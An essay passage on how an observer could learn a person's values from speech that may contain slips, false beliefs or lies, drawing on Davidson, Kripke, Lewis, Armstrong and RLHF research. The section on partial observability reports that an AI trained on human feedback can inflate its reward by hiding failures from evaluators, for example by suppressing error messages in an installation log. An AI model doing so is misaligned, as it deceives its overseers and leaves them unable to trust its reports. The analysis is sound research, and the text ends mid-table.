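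With the gentler prior, the odds never exceed 3 to 1, however long Ana talks. For any smooth prior f with positive density at both ends, the odds approach f(1)/f(0) as she repeats herself, where f(1) is the density at perfect truthfulness and f(0) is the density at perfect deceit. The long-run odds therefore depend only on what the observer thought of such speakers in advance.

The observer may still learn a great deal about what Ana will say. If his prior on r is uniform, nine statements for tea raise the chance that the tenth will also be for tea to 10 in 11. Because that prior is symmetric, the odds on her actual preference do not change. An observer who correctly predicts ninety per cent of Ana's statements might easily believe that he knows her preference too.

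Methods that learn from human judgements generally settle the matter by assumption. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) has people choose between two items and assumes they are more likely to pick the better one when the difference is large or when their "rationality parameter" β is high. Each teacher has a different β, and the method assumes all of these values are known. This corresponds to the right-hand column of the table. *Snorkel* (2017), which combines many noisy labels into training data, has a theoretical guarantee that the error rate shrinks exponentially as labellers are added, provided their average accuracy is above one half. At exactly one half, the formula gives an error rate of at most 1, which is true of any method.

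Some evidence suggests that the assumption is reasonable for ordinary labelling. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) cites several studies in which paid online workers at worst answered at random and did not work against the people who had hired them. An observer who transferred this to Ana would put little weight on values of r below one half and make steady progress. But accuracy in labelling can be measured because someone can look up the answers, and nobody can look up Ana's preference to check how often she reports it correctly. Whether people report their values as reliably as they label photographs is a separate empirical question, and answering it requires some access to values other than what people say.

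In conversation, people usually correct misunderstandings. If a system brings Ana coffee, she can say that she asked for tea and meant it. But corrections are utterances too, and σ already includes what she would say on receiving the wrong drink. On the inverted reading, Ana talks about her wants as if they were reversed, so she will complain when she gets the drink she hoped for. Armstrong gives the example of a person who says "I am not racist" and then adds that the previous statement was true. A correction changes the odds only if the observer has reason to trust corrections more than the remarks they correct. If the observer has a symmetric prior for remarks but assumes that corrections are right two times in three, nine corrections in favor of tea yield odds of 512 to 1, and those odds come entirely from the assumption about corrections.

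A speaker's face might help reveal whether she holds the values she claims. Armstrong observes in *Using lying to detect human values* that people who claim values they plainly lack often grimace and hesitate, and he finds this puzzling. If nobody could check a person's values even in principle, there would seem to be no reason for the signs of lying to show. His explanation begins with humans' model of their own values. But to use a grimace as evidence, an observer must already know that grimaces go with false claims about values, and to learn that, somebody had to judge which claims were false.

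Armstrong also considers accepting the circularity. One could collect a very large number of statements about values and about how far to trust those statements, train a system on them, and treat the result as the *definition* of human values. He thinks this would not be completely useless but would probably fail hideously in some edge cases.

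## Misspeaking and false belief

People often misreport what they want without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose Ben has a long night's drive ahead of him and wants to stay awake. At a café he says "I'd like a decaf, please", and the waiter brings him coffee that won't help. Any of these errors could be responsible:

- A *slip*: the speaker produces words that he did not intend. Ben meant to say "a regular", and "decaf" came out.
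- A *malapropism*: the speaker produces the words he intended but misunderstands them. Ben thinks "decaf" means coffee of double strength.
- A *false belief*: the speaker uses the right words for a wrong thought. Ben knows that decaf is coffee without caffeine, but he believes that caffeine makes people drowsy.

The three errors belong to different parts of a reading: the slip to Ben's speaking rule, the malapropism to the meanings he gives his words, and the false belief to his beliefs. His values are the same in all three cases. On another reading, Ben made no error, because he has given up on the drive and wants to sleep.

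Further evidence can often separate the three errors.

| What happens next | Slip | Malapropism | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben hears what he said | He often corrects himself | He notices nothing | He notices nothing |
| He orders again the next night | He says "regular" | He says "decaf" | He says "decaf" |
| Someone asks him what decaf is | "Coffee without caffeine" | "Extra-strong coffee" | "Coffee without caffeine" |
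| Someone shows him that caffeine keeps people awake | He knew that already | He knew that already | He changes his mind about what to drink |
| Someone shows him a dictionary | He knew that already | He changes the word he uses | He knew that already |

None of these tests is conclusive. People miss some of their own slips, and a slip can become a habit, as when a father regularly calls his younger son by the elder one's name. Ben's answers are also remarks, as open to error as his first one. The table is also based on the assumption that Ben wants to stay awake. If he switches to regular coffee when the waiter mentions caffeine, he may have corrected a false belief, or he may have wanted to sleep and given way to a waiter who seemed to think he should stay awake.

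### The ketch and the yawl

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) imagines that you and a friend see a ketch sail by, and the friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the small rear mast, the jigger, stands. The friend may have misjudged the jigger's position and formed a false belief. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he uses the word "yawl" differently from you and has made no mistake about the boat.

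This verdict depends heavily on background knowledge, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one person in ten swaps the two words, and people misjudge the jigger once in a hundred times in clear weather. Looking at a ketch, the friend will say "yawl" if he makes exactly one of these errors, so the odds are 0.1 × 0.99 to 0.9 × 0.01, or 11 to 1, that he swapped the words. In fog thick enough for people to misjudge the jigger half the time, the odds become 9 to 1 that he misjudged it. If he makes both errors, he calls the ketch a ketch, and neither error is noticed.

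The yawl example illustrates Davidson's claim that an interpreter must work out beliefs and meanings together. If we know only that someone holds a sentence true, we could infer his belief from his meaning or his meaning from his belief, but we start with neither. Davidson therefore begins with charity, the assumption that speaker and interpreter mostly agree, and treats errors as departures from that agreement. He writes that "there are no mistakes to make" until the interpreter has matched the speaker's sentences with her own.

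He also makes a much stronger claim, that when others think differently from us, no principle or evidence can force us to attribute the difference to their beliefs rather than their concepts. This seems too strong in the yawl case, since one could row over to the boat and ask the friend to put his hand on the jigger and explain what makes a boat a yawl. But that test works because the friend and the questioner already agree about "jigger", "hand" and most other words.

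The claim is more persuasive when the surrounding words are also in doubt. Davidson imagines a Minister of Scientific Language who orders people to talk about bodily states instead of feelings and thoughts. Someone who obeys may have changed how he thinks, or he may be using the new phrases exactly as he used the old ones. Whether people keep or change their vocabulary doesn't settle whether their thinking has changed.

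When people talk about values, it is often unclear whether they have a false belief or mean something unexpected by a word. Suppose a woman says that freedom matters to her more than anything, and then campaigns for strict controls on what her neighbours may build. She may be wrong about what the controls would do, or her idea of "freedom" may include an unspoilt view. An interpreter can ask her, but she would explain herself with words like "liberty", "rights" and "interference", whose meanings are about as uncertain. Davidson's method also uses only sentences that the speaker holds true. He notes that a fuller theory would include other attitudes, such as wishing a sentence true, and an observer trying to learn someone's values is looking for those attitudes.

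### Understanding the wrong word

Malapropisms seem to be the least troublesome kind of error, since listeners usually work out what the speaker meant. Davidson's *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* collects examples associated with the radio comedy writer Goodman Ace, such as "We're all cremated equal" and "hitting the nail right on the thumb". The standard meaning is absurd or out of place, which alerts the listener, and the intended word often sounds similar. Understanding hardly depends on who made the mistake. When Davidson first read the article about Ace, he wrongly thought that its author had misused "malaprop" as a common noun, but he understood the sentence anyway.

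Davidson rejects the usual picture of language, in which speaker and listener learn the same system of meanings in advance and then apply it. He distinguishes a listener's *prior theory*, how she is prepared to interpret the speaker, from her *passing theory*, how she actually interprets the remark. For the speaker, the prior theory is what he expects the listener to be prepared for, and the passing theory is the one he intends her to use.

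The essay's title comes from Mrs Malaprop, the character in Sheridan's play who gave the error its name. She says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. A listener who doesn't know her habits has a prior theory on which the phrase is about epitaphs, but if he understands her, his passing theory agrees with hers. Communication therefore requires the two passing theories to match, and neither person can have learned a passing theory beforehand, because it covers only this remark on this occasion. Davidson thinks there are no strict rules for arriving at one, and that people do it by "wit, luck, and wisdom", starting from their own vocabulary and what they know of how others make themselves understood. He concludes that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is anything like what many philosophers and linguists have supposed, namely a clearly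 defined structure that people acquire and then apply to cases.

If Davidson is right, the meanings in a reading can't be a fixed dictionary, and an interpreter who may revise them for each remark has many more ways to explain one that doesn't fit. But Davidson holds that a speaker can give a word a new meaning only if he expects his listener to pick it up. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty claims to mean "a nice knockdown argument" by "glory". Davidson denies that he can, because Humpty Dumpty knows that Alice has no way of working it out. This limit excludes wildly arbitrary meanings, at least for speakers who want to be understood.

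It helps less with Ben. Ace's remarks sound wrong, but an order for decaf is ordinary, so the waiter has no reason to suspect that Ben meant another word unless he knows Ben is about to drive all night. Listeners are best at catching malapropisms when they already know roughly what the speaker wants. An observer who is still trying to learn that will miss the plausible ones, which are the ones that mislead him. Reading the conversation afterwards makes his task harder still, because the speaker chose the words for someone else and the observer can't ask questions.

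### When the mistake is a habit

An observer might try to take meaning directly from use, without guessing about error. Philosophers call this view dispositionalism: what a speaker means by a word depends on how she is disposed to use it. Saul Kripke attacked it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he offered the book as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", so it may not be quite what Wittgenstein thought.

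Kripke's best-known example is a rule called quaddition. It gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise it gives 5. Someone who has never added larger numbers has a record that fits both rules, and a sceptic asks what made it true that she meant addition. The obvious reply is that she *would* have answered 125 if anyone had asked her for 68 + 57. The error objection is one of Kripke's replies to this, and it goes as follows:

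1. Whatever fixes what a speaker means by "+" must also settle which of her answers are correct.
2. Some speakers are disposed to make mistakes, and to make the same ones every time.
3. If their dispositions fixed what they meant, these answers would be correct applications of a different rule.
4. To keep them as mistakes, we must set some dispositions aside, and we can't tell which ones without already knowing what the speaker means.

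The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who systematically fails to carry when she adds, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. Her answers match a rule that adds each column without carrying.

| Sum | Addition | Column rule | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 13 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 23 + 45 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| 19 + 19 | 38 | 28 | 28 |
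| 27 + 35 | 62 | 52 | 52 |

Smith never carries when she adds, but 55 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits leave nothing to carry, so her answers will often match everyone else's. She may mean addition and get many sums wrong, or she may mean a rule that adds each column separately, in which case all her answers are correct. We would ordinarily say she means addition, but the column rule fits her answers without assuming she makes mistakes.

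Simplicity doesn't clearly help an observer decide which rule Smith intends to follow. Lewis argued that adding is a more natural thing to intend than quadding, because quadding involves doing different things in different cases. The column rule doesn't involve that. It is a simpler procedure than addition, since it leaves out a step, but a less natural relation between numbers, since it depends on our writing them in base ten. The observer's conclusion will therefore depend on whether he compares procedures or relations.

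One might instead count only the answers a speaker would stand by, and treat those she is disposed to withdraw as errors. Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, objects that some people never withdraw their wrong answers and others withdraw right ones. Self-correction has the same weakness as a test for slips, but that test needs to work only most of the time.

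### Ideal conditions and normal conditions

A more ambitious reply counts only the answers that Smith would give in ideal conditions. If "ideal" means conditions in which she gives the right answers, the account is circular, because it was supposed to explain what makes an answer right. If it means conditions in which she never tires and has enough memory for any calculation, she would give the sum if she meant addition but the column result if she meant the column rule, so we would still have to know which she meant. Kripke maintained that a little experimentation would show that looking for a better definition is futile. Guardo points out that Kripke never proved this, but also rejects the ideal-conditions account, arguing that the dispositions it needs do not exist.

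Jared Warren (2020) tried to define suitable conditions without mentioning meaning. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, sets out his proposal. A speaker means addition if she is disposed to answer with the sum and this disposition meets three conditions:

- *Normality*: it holds in situations where nothing is interfering with her general mental functioning, such as drink or exhaustion.
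- *Generality*: she answers this way in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant class.
- *Stability*: as her independent attempts accumulate, the proportion of other answers approaches zero.

Warren's conditions deal well with an ordinary slip. If someone forgets to carry at the seventeenth step of a long sum, they count it as a mistake because she reliably carries there in normal situations. They deal less well with Smith, who drops the carry on every attempt, even when sober and rested. The conditions seem to imply that Smith means the column rule and that her arithmetic is perfect.

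Berg argues that the conditions don't rule out strange rules for people who add normally. One such rule follows quaddition on every attempt whose number in the sequence is prime, and addition on the rest. Primes make up 25 of the first hundred numbers but only about 8 per cent of the first million, and their share keeps falling towards zero. Someone who always adds therefore departs from this rule on a vanishing proportion of attempts, so her disposition is stable for the strange rule as well. The conditions give no reason to prefer addition for fitting every answer instead of nearly every answer, because they tolerate a few misfits to allow for a speaker's occasional mistakes.

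Berg also describes a speaker who sees cows on a foggy night and calls them horses. Warren can say that the speaker's daylight habits fix what she means, but Berg replies that this brings back ideal conditions and their circularity. Berg's reply seems too quick, because Warren describes normal situations without mentioning meaning, and a person standing in fog still has her daylight habits.

His example of elms and beeches, borrowed from Hilary Putnam, is harder to answer. Suppose a woman calls both kinds of tree "elms". She knows that elms and beeches are different and that the word "elm" applies to only one of them, but can't tell them apart. She calls beeches "elms" even on a clear day with nothing interfering with her mind, so on Warren's account she means "elm or beech" and has made no mistake. Yet if a botanist corrected her, she would probably accept the correction. Berg observes of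 a similar case, with cows and horses, that accepting the correction makes sense only if the speaker meant the narrower thing all along.

Warren admits that his conditions may fail to exclude some errors. Berg thinks this concession defeats the account. It was supposed to explain what makes an answer an error, but any error the conditions allow must be an error by some other standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the related problem that infinitely many rules differ from addition for some inputs, and it is hard to see how a description of normal situations could exclude them all without stipulating that the speaker means addition. The wider dispute remains open, and Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, treats Kripke's puzzle as unsolved.

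These objections are most damaging to attempts to build meaning out of separate habits, one word at a time. In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, Jackman instead treats all of a speaker's habits together as the standard by which any one of them can be wrong. If a speaker calls a distant raccoon in poor light a "cat", she is mistaken because this conflicts with her more firmly entrenched habit of calling the same animal a "raccoon" when she gets closer.

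We can test this with Smith by asking her to count out 19 beans, then another 19, and then the whole pile. If she finds 38 and says she must have added wrongly, the link between adding and counting mattered more to her than her habit with columns. If she says that there are 38 beans but that 19 + 19 is still 28, she is probably following another rule. People's responses to the facts are useful evidence because the facts bring two of their habits into conflict, and they have to give one up.

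Jackman's approach still needs a way to decide which habits are more deeply entrenched, and an obstinate speaker may defend the wrong one. This is less of a problem for an observer trying to work out what Smith probably means than for a philosopher asking what makes her words mean what they do. But checking for coherence can't rule out an inverted reading, because a speaker who reverses all her wants has no conflicting habits to expose.

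### Mistakes about what one wants

Some wishes depend on false beliefs. A patient with a cold asks his doctor for antibiotics because he thinks they kill viruses. He ultimately wants to get well, but antibiotics won't help. If the doctor explains this and he withdraws the request, she can conclude that he wanted the pills only as a means to recovery. If he still asks for them, he may not believe her, or he may want the reassurance of leaving with a prescription.

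People can also hold false beliefs about their own wishes. Suppose a man says for years that he wants to live in the country, and means it, but is miserable once he moves there. He may never have valued country life, he may have valued it until the move changed him, or he may still value it even though it makes him unhappy. Living in the country tests his belief about what he values, but it may also change what he values. The doctor doesn't have this problem, because learning about viruses is unlikely to change whether the patient wants to get well.

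Even a sincere speaker tells us only what he *believes* he wants. Unless we assume something about how well people know their own values, any honest account he gives is compatible with any values, because he could be wrong about all of them.

Davidson defends self-knowledge in another essay. He argues that speakers can be wrong about what their own words mean, but that an interpreter has to presume that they usually know, since otherwise she could not interpret them. If a speaker knows what he means by a sentence and knows that he holds it true, he knows what he believes. Applied to "I want to live in the country", the argument shows that the man knows he believes he wants to live there, but not whether that belief is true.

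### Learning from people who see only part of what happened

The effect of false beliefs can be described more precisely in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training AI systems. People compare pairs of outputs or actions and say which they prefer. A program fits a reward function to their choices, and the system then learns to maximise that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when these people see only part of what the system did.

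Let s be a complete course of events and G(s) its value to the evaluator. She doesn't see s. She sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about how probable each course of events is. The paper assumes that she scores what she sees by its expected value,

score(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s), with the sum taken over all courses of events s,

and that she prefers o to o′ with probability

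1 / (1 + exp(−β[score(o) − score(o′)])),

where β measures how consistently she chooses the option with the higher score. If the learner knows β, enough comparisons will reveal all the differences between her scores. The remaining problem is to get from the scores back to G.

A system that installs software may succeed, fail with an error message, or fail and hide the message. Success and a hidden failure both produce a clean log. An evaluator might value success at 10, a visible failure at 0 and a hidden failure at −10. If she is 90 per cent confident that the installation worked when she sees a clean log, she gives clean logs a score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, and logs with an error message a score of 0.

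A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will credit hidden failures with 8 points, although she would hate them. The system can then raise its reward by hiding its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the system leads the evaluator to overrate its performance. They also describe *overjustification*, in which the system gives up something she values to make a better impression on her. They prove that if a system trained on this naive assumption does worse by her real values than the best possible system, it must show at least one of these faults relative to that system.

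Now suppose that the learner knows her beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues show that her choices sometimes determine the values of all courses of events up to an added constant, which is harmless. In other realistic cases some ambiguity remains, however much feedback she gives. The installation example is one of these. Several sets of values give a clean log the same score:

| Success | Failure with message | Hidden failure | Score of a clean log |
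|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −10 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 7.2 + 0.8 = 8 |
| 7 | 0 | 17 | 6.3 + 1.7 = 8 |

In the last row, a hidden failure is the best outcome. Although the learner knows everything about the evaluator's beliefs, it can't tell whether she would hate or love a hidden failure. In general, we can change G by any amounts that average to zero under each of her beliefs without changing her feedback. The paper rules out some of these changes by requiring G to be a sum of rewards for individual situations.

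Scores she gives when her beliefs are different can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the log is sometimes cut short, and she then considers success and hidden failure equally likely. Suppose also that the missing text doesn't change how much she values either outcome. If she gives these logs a score of 0, the values of success and hidden failure must add up to zero. Given her score of 8 for clean logs, the only possible values are then 10 for success and −10 for hidden failure.

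That solution depends on knowing what she believes. Suppose the learner wrongly thinks that she distrusts clean logs and that, on seeing one, she gives the installation only a 10 per cent chance of having succeeded. From the same scores, the learner would now infer that success is worth −10 to her and hidden failure 10, since 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Every value has the wrong sign, yet the learner's account fits all of her feedback exactly. That account is a numerical version of the mistaken Ana in the earlier table, who takes coffee for tea.

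If the evaluator may believe anything at all, we can learn almost nothing about her values from her feedback. Take any values on which at least one outcome is better than another. For each log, we can attribute to her a belief that gives the best and worst outcomes whatever probabilities produce the observed score, rescaling the values if necessary. If her scores differ at all, we can rule out only complete indifference, and only because we assume that she chooses by expected value.

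In the later paper *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré (2025) look for a weaker requirement than exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs. They introduce a condition, belief model covering, that lets the learner use a more flexible model in place of an exact one. They also tentatively suggest using the internal representations of adapted AI models as a proxy for what evaluators believe. This could make learning from mistaken people more practical, but the model of their beliefs still needs a source other than the feedback it is meant to interpret. One option is to ask the evaluator each time whether she thinks the software installed correctly, then run it to check. If she answers honestly, this would show how often a clean log misleads her, without assuming anything about her values.

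## Lying

Asking the evaluator what she believes helps only if she is honest, because someone who wants to hide an opinion can also hide it when answering the follow-up question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which not all philosophers accept: to lie is to tell another person something one believes is false, intending that person to believe it is true. A politician who sincerely reports that the enemy has terrible weapons is therefore mistaken, not lying, if there are none. A lie can also happen to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing he is somewhere else, and the guards find him there. The same can happen with wants. A student may tell her parents that she longs to be a doctor, think she is lying,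 and discover in her second year that it was true.

People can also deceive with true statements. In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler imagines Judith, who has just tasted her brother Quentin's disgusting cake. "This is the best dessert I've had all week," she tells him. Her remark is true because her only other dessert that week was a badly burned baking experiment, but Quentin takes it as a compliment. A system that interpreted the remark as people normally do would make the same mistake and conclude that Judith likes the cake. It could avoid this mistake by taking her strictly at her word, but it would then learn only that she prefers the cake to the burned dessert.

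Lying, on the traditional definition, requires a statement, so someone who says nothing has not lied, even if she meant to deceive. Silence counts as a statement only where people have agreed on what it signals. In a 1987 California case, a court treated a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand as a "no" and found him guilty of perjury. A system that interprets a lack of complaints as contentment applies a similar rule, but the people it serves may not know that rule.

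Philosophers disagree most about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. A witness who fears the defendant may give false testimony without expecting anyone in court to believe it. Many philosophers call this a lie, although the traditional definition excludes it. The dispute matters little to a system that takes statements at face value, because it would misjudge the witness's beliefs either way. But a speaker who intends to deceive has a reason to interfere with the rest of the evidence.

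### Evidence that fits the lie

Suppose Ben orders a decaf before a long drive at night. He knows what decaf is and wants to stay awake, but his boss has forbidden him to drive at night, and the waiter is friendly with his boss. Ben orders the decaf so that the waiter will think he is going home to bed, and plans to buy caffeine tablets down the road.

The tests that separated a slip from a malapropism or a false belief don't expose Ben's lie. He hears his own order and doesn't correct it. He orders decaf again the next night, defines the word correctly, and says he already knew about caffeine. At every step he responds as a man who wanted to sleep would. People in error give themselves away because they don't know what to conceal, but Ben does, and he can work out what the waiter will infer from each reply.

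Consistent lies are harder for an observer to correct for than accidental errors. Suppose he asks a woman three different questions to find out whether she prefers tea or coffee, starting from even odds. If each answer has an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong by accident, three answers in favour of tea give odds of 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1, that she prefers tea. If instead nobody makes mistakes, but one person in five lies about her preference and keeps her answers consistent, the same three answers give odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and thirty answers would give the same odds.

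Consistent lying takes effort. Ben has to drink the decaf, remember his story and avoid being seen with the tablets. An observer may catch him buying them at the petrol station, but if he expects to be watched there, he can buy them elsewhere.

### Truthfulness and trust

Ben can deceive the waiter only because "decaf" has a settled meaning, which comes from how other people use the word. David Lewis gave an account of this in *Languages and Language* (1975). A language, in his sense, assigns truth conditions to sentences, and a population uses a language L when a convention of truthfulness and trust in L prevails among its members. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes his definition of truthfulness, "to try never to utter any sentences" of L that are not true in L. Trust, roughly, is the belief that others are truthful in L.

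A convention is more than a shared habit. Take driving on the left:

- Nearly everyone does it.
- Everyone expects the others to do it.
- That expectation gives each driver a good reason to do it too.
- Everyone prefers that all drivers keep left, given that most do.
- Keeping right would have worked in the same way if people had settled on that.
- All of this is common knowledge.

If we replace "drive on the left" with "say only what is true in English", we get a convention of truthfulness in English.

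Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, adapts the account to single sentences. The core of his version is that a sentence means p in a population if people ordinarily believe p when they utter it, and ordinarily come to believe p when they hear it, unless they already believed it. The remaining clauses of the definition make these regularities conventional.

Berstler uses Lewis's account to explain why lying seems worse than misleading. If Judith had said that the cake was delicious, she would have broken the convention of truthfulness while relying on everyone else to keep it, which Berstler considers unfair. Her actual remark, about the best dessert of the week, follows the convention. She may still have wronged Quentin, but she has not taken unfair advantage of other English speakers.

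### Populations of liars

Lewis's account implies different things about a population in which nearly everyone lies, depending on the listeners. The table applies Speaks's version to the sentence "The tea is hot".

| Population | What speakers believe when they say it | What listeners come to believe | What it means there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful speakers, trusting listeners | The tea is hot | The tea is hot | The tea is hot |
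| Liars whom listeners believe | The tea is not hot | The tea is hot | No meaning |
| Liars whom listeners ignore | The tea is not hot | Nothing new | No meaning |
| People who openly say the opposite of what they think | The tea is not hot | The tea is not hot | The tea is not hot |

In the two middle rows, no single belief goes with both saying the sentence and hearing it, so the sentence has no meaning in that population. The second row also looks unstable, because listeners would keep burning their tongues.

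Lewis considered this objection in *Languages and Language*. He imagined a population of inveterate liars who are untruthful in a language L more often than not, and he denied that the population uses L. He thought the situation so extraordinary that ordinary usage does not settle what we should call it. He allowed that each liar might individually use L if the liar wrongly believed he was an untruthful exception in a population where the convention prevailed. In that respect the liar resembles a madman who speaks the language of an imaginary community.

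The people in the last row do have a language, in which every sentence means the negation of what it means in English. They all expect the reversal, which gives each of them a reason to follow it, though English would have served them equally well. They can learn this language without memorising each sentence, because Massey's swaps work here too: "hot" means not hot, and "and" means or. On Lewis's account these people tell the truth. To deceive a neighbour about hot tea, one of them would have to say "The tea is hot", which in their language means that it is not.

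This result applies only to statements. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that requests and other speech acts need their own conventions, unless one stretches "truthfulness and trust" to cover them, as Lewis does. This limits the result's use for value learning, because people often express their wants as requests. An observer who knows that the population reverses its statements still doesn't know what to bring someone who says "Tea, please".

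### Whether the convention excludes the inverted reading

On Lewis's account, a whole population cannot use English and mostly lie in it. But an observer can still describe the same people as truthful speakers of a reversed English, in which "I prefer tea" means that the speaker prefers coffee. To choose between English and its reversal, he has to know what the speakers believe. If they say that the tea is hot, he can touch the pot and assume that people usually know when tea is hot, but he has no comparable way to check what someone wants.

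The account is even less able to rule out that one person reports the opposite of what she wants but reports everything else correctly. Lewis's convention tolerates exceptions, so Ana could lie about her favourite drink every day of her life while her neighbours maintained English as a shared language.

Whole topics may be exceptions too. Speaks mentions an objection from O'Leary-Hawthorne about sentences such as "The number of trees in Canada is odd". Good evidence for this would be hard to get, so hearing it would not make listeners believe it more strongly, yet it plainly has a meaning. As a possible repair for sentences that people almost never use seriously, Speaks considers taking the meanings of words from sentences that people do use seriously and building the meanings of the others from those. This would help with "I don't care about looks", which many people say and few believe.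 But if its meaning comes from other sentences, nearly everyone who says it could be lying.

Lewis's account therefore presupposes honesty and gives no way to test for it. A visitor who knows that a town speaks English can infer that its inhabitants are mostly truthful, which is some reason to believe Ana when she mentions the weather. It is a weaker reason to believe what she says she wants, because the convention could survive even if people were not honest about their wants.

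In *Language Use Without Conventions*, Schwarz questions whether truthfulness is a convention. Lewis's account requires that other people's truthfulness give each person a good reason to be truthful in return. Driving on the same side of the road as everyone else meets this requirement, since nobody gains by driving on the other side. But if other people will believe whatever I say, lying may serve me better. Schwarz suggests that we are often truthful because we fear social sanctions, which makes language more like enforced cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party would do better by cheating. Lewis had an answer to a related worry. *Philosophy 190* (2014), an assignment for a university course on his work, quotes him as agreeing that truthfulness among decent people is a social contract but denying that this stops it from being a convention as well.

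If Schwarz is right about sanctions, people should be most truthful where others can catch them lying. Customers will soon catch a shopkeeper who lies about his opening hours, but a guest who falsely says she loves opera is unlikely to be caught.

Schwarz's other objections concern what it takes to have a language and are less relevant to honesty. He argues that French speakers who thought their language was innate would still be using French, even though they might not think any other language was possible for them. A commenter replied that people need to know only the separate facts that make up a convention, and that only a theorist has to call it one. Schwarz also imagines Martians who communicate by telepathy and emit French sounds as a by-product. They say "il pleut" only when it rains, and everyone knows this, but he doubts that they use French. He therefore thinks that Lewis's conditions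 are too strong, but that a mere regularity of truthfulness and trust is too weak.

Schwarz argues in *Language Use Without Trust* that the requirement of trust adds very little to Lewis's account. A convention of truthfulness already includes the expectation that others will be truthful, which is what trust amounts to. He finds only far-fetched exceptions, such as a community whose members all want everyone to be truthful but don't all want everyone to believe that everyone is. If he is right, almost everything in the account depends on truthfulness, which an observer can't take for granted when people might be lying.

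### Labelled lies

An engineer might try to avoid the theory by training a system on known lies so that it can recognise new ones. Armstrong objects in *Normative assumptions* that each label is another human statement, which leads to a regress. If speakers label their own remarks, liars will label their lies as true. If other people do the labelling, the system learns what they say about the speakers, which depends on their own biases and willingness to mislead. A third group could check the labels, but its verdicts would also be statements, so the system would still rely on human testimony however many groups were added.

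The regress would be vicious if no label could count for anything until another label had confirmed it. But people routinely check imperfect sources against one another. Suppose two labellers judge the same statements independently, and each is right with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree at a rate of

a² + (1 − a)².

If two labellers are each right 80 per cent of the time, they agree on 68 per cent of the statements. If each is right only 20 per cent of the time, they also agree on 68 per cent. Agreement therefore shows how far the labellers are from guessing, but not whether they do better or worse than guessing. Adding more labellers wouldn't help, because swapping every labeller's rate of being right with their rate of being wrong leaves all the rates of agreement unchanged. The observer has to assume that labellers are right more often than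 they are wrong. With that assumption, the labels become useful evidence without an endless series of checks.

He also has to assume that the labellers err independently. If most people overestimate how much they care about strangers, labellers will agree in accepting speakers' overestimates, because these match how the labellers see themselves. Armstrong's objection to using different people as labellers is strongest in cases like this.

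A record can sometimes replace the labeller. Suppose a man says he paid for the theatre tickets, but the receipt shows his sister's card. The receipt establishes that his statement is false, but he may have forgotten rather than lied. A recording from the same evening, in which he thanks his sister for paying, makes forgetting unlikely. People can forge receipts and edit recordings, but the theatre had no reason to care who paid. For statements of fact, then, the regress can stop at modest assumptions about memory and record-keeping, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the man's honesty.

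We can rarely verify what people say they value. Suppose a man says he wants to see more of his mother, but his calendar shows no visits for a year. He may be lying, or he may be exhausted, dread the drive, or keep putting it off and feel terrible about it. His calendar counts against his words only if we assume something about his planner, the process that turns his wants into actions.

Factual records can help expose lies about values in two ways. First, many remarks about values include a checkable claim. If a woman says she has wanted to be a vet since she was seven, her childhood diary may show otherwise. Second, an observer could use receipts to identify a person's factual lies, learn how she behaves when telling them, and look for the same behaviour when she talks about her values. This second method assumes that people behave similarly when telling both kinds of lie. They may not,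 because someone who lies about loving her job has much less reason to fear being caught than someone who lies about a purchase.

Armstrong proposes a partial solution. People would first choose the emotions they consider important and the narratives they use to make sense of themselves, and train a system to recognise these in humans. The system would then study what people say about their values, ask its own questions, and work out which answers are reliable without human labels for reliability. Armstrong concedes that recognising emotions also depends on human labels, but he requires this recognition only to be better than chance. He suspects that his method would be less likely to collapse into pathological behaviour than one that derived all its categories from people's answers, but he offers no experiment to support this.

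### A question that liars answer correctly

Under strict conditions, a questioner can learn the truth from a liar without knowing that he is one or which of his words means "yes". The philosopher George Boolos published the best-known example in 1996 and called it the hardest logic puzzle ever. He credited the logician Raymond Smullyan with the original idea and the computer scientist John McCarthy with adding the unknown words.

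*A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever* (Rabern and Rabern, 2008) gives the puzzle in Boolos's form. Three gods are called True, False and Random, but you don't know which is which. True always speaks truly, False always speaks falsely, and Random does one or the other at random. You may ask three yes-or-no questions, each addressed to one god, and must then identify all three. The gods understand English but answer in their own language with "da" or "ja", which mean yes and no, but you don't know which word means which.

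If you ask the god True or the god False a plain question Q, you learn nothing about Q from the answer "ja", because you don't know whether the god is honest or lying, or whether "ja" means yes or no. You can solve this by asking, "If I asked you Q, would you say 'ja'?" The table shows all eight cases.

| Correct answer to Q | God | "Ja" means | What he would say to Q | Would he say "ja" to Q? | What he says to the longer question |
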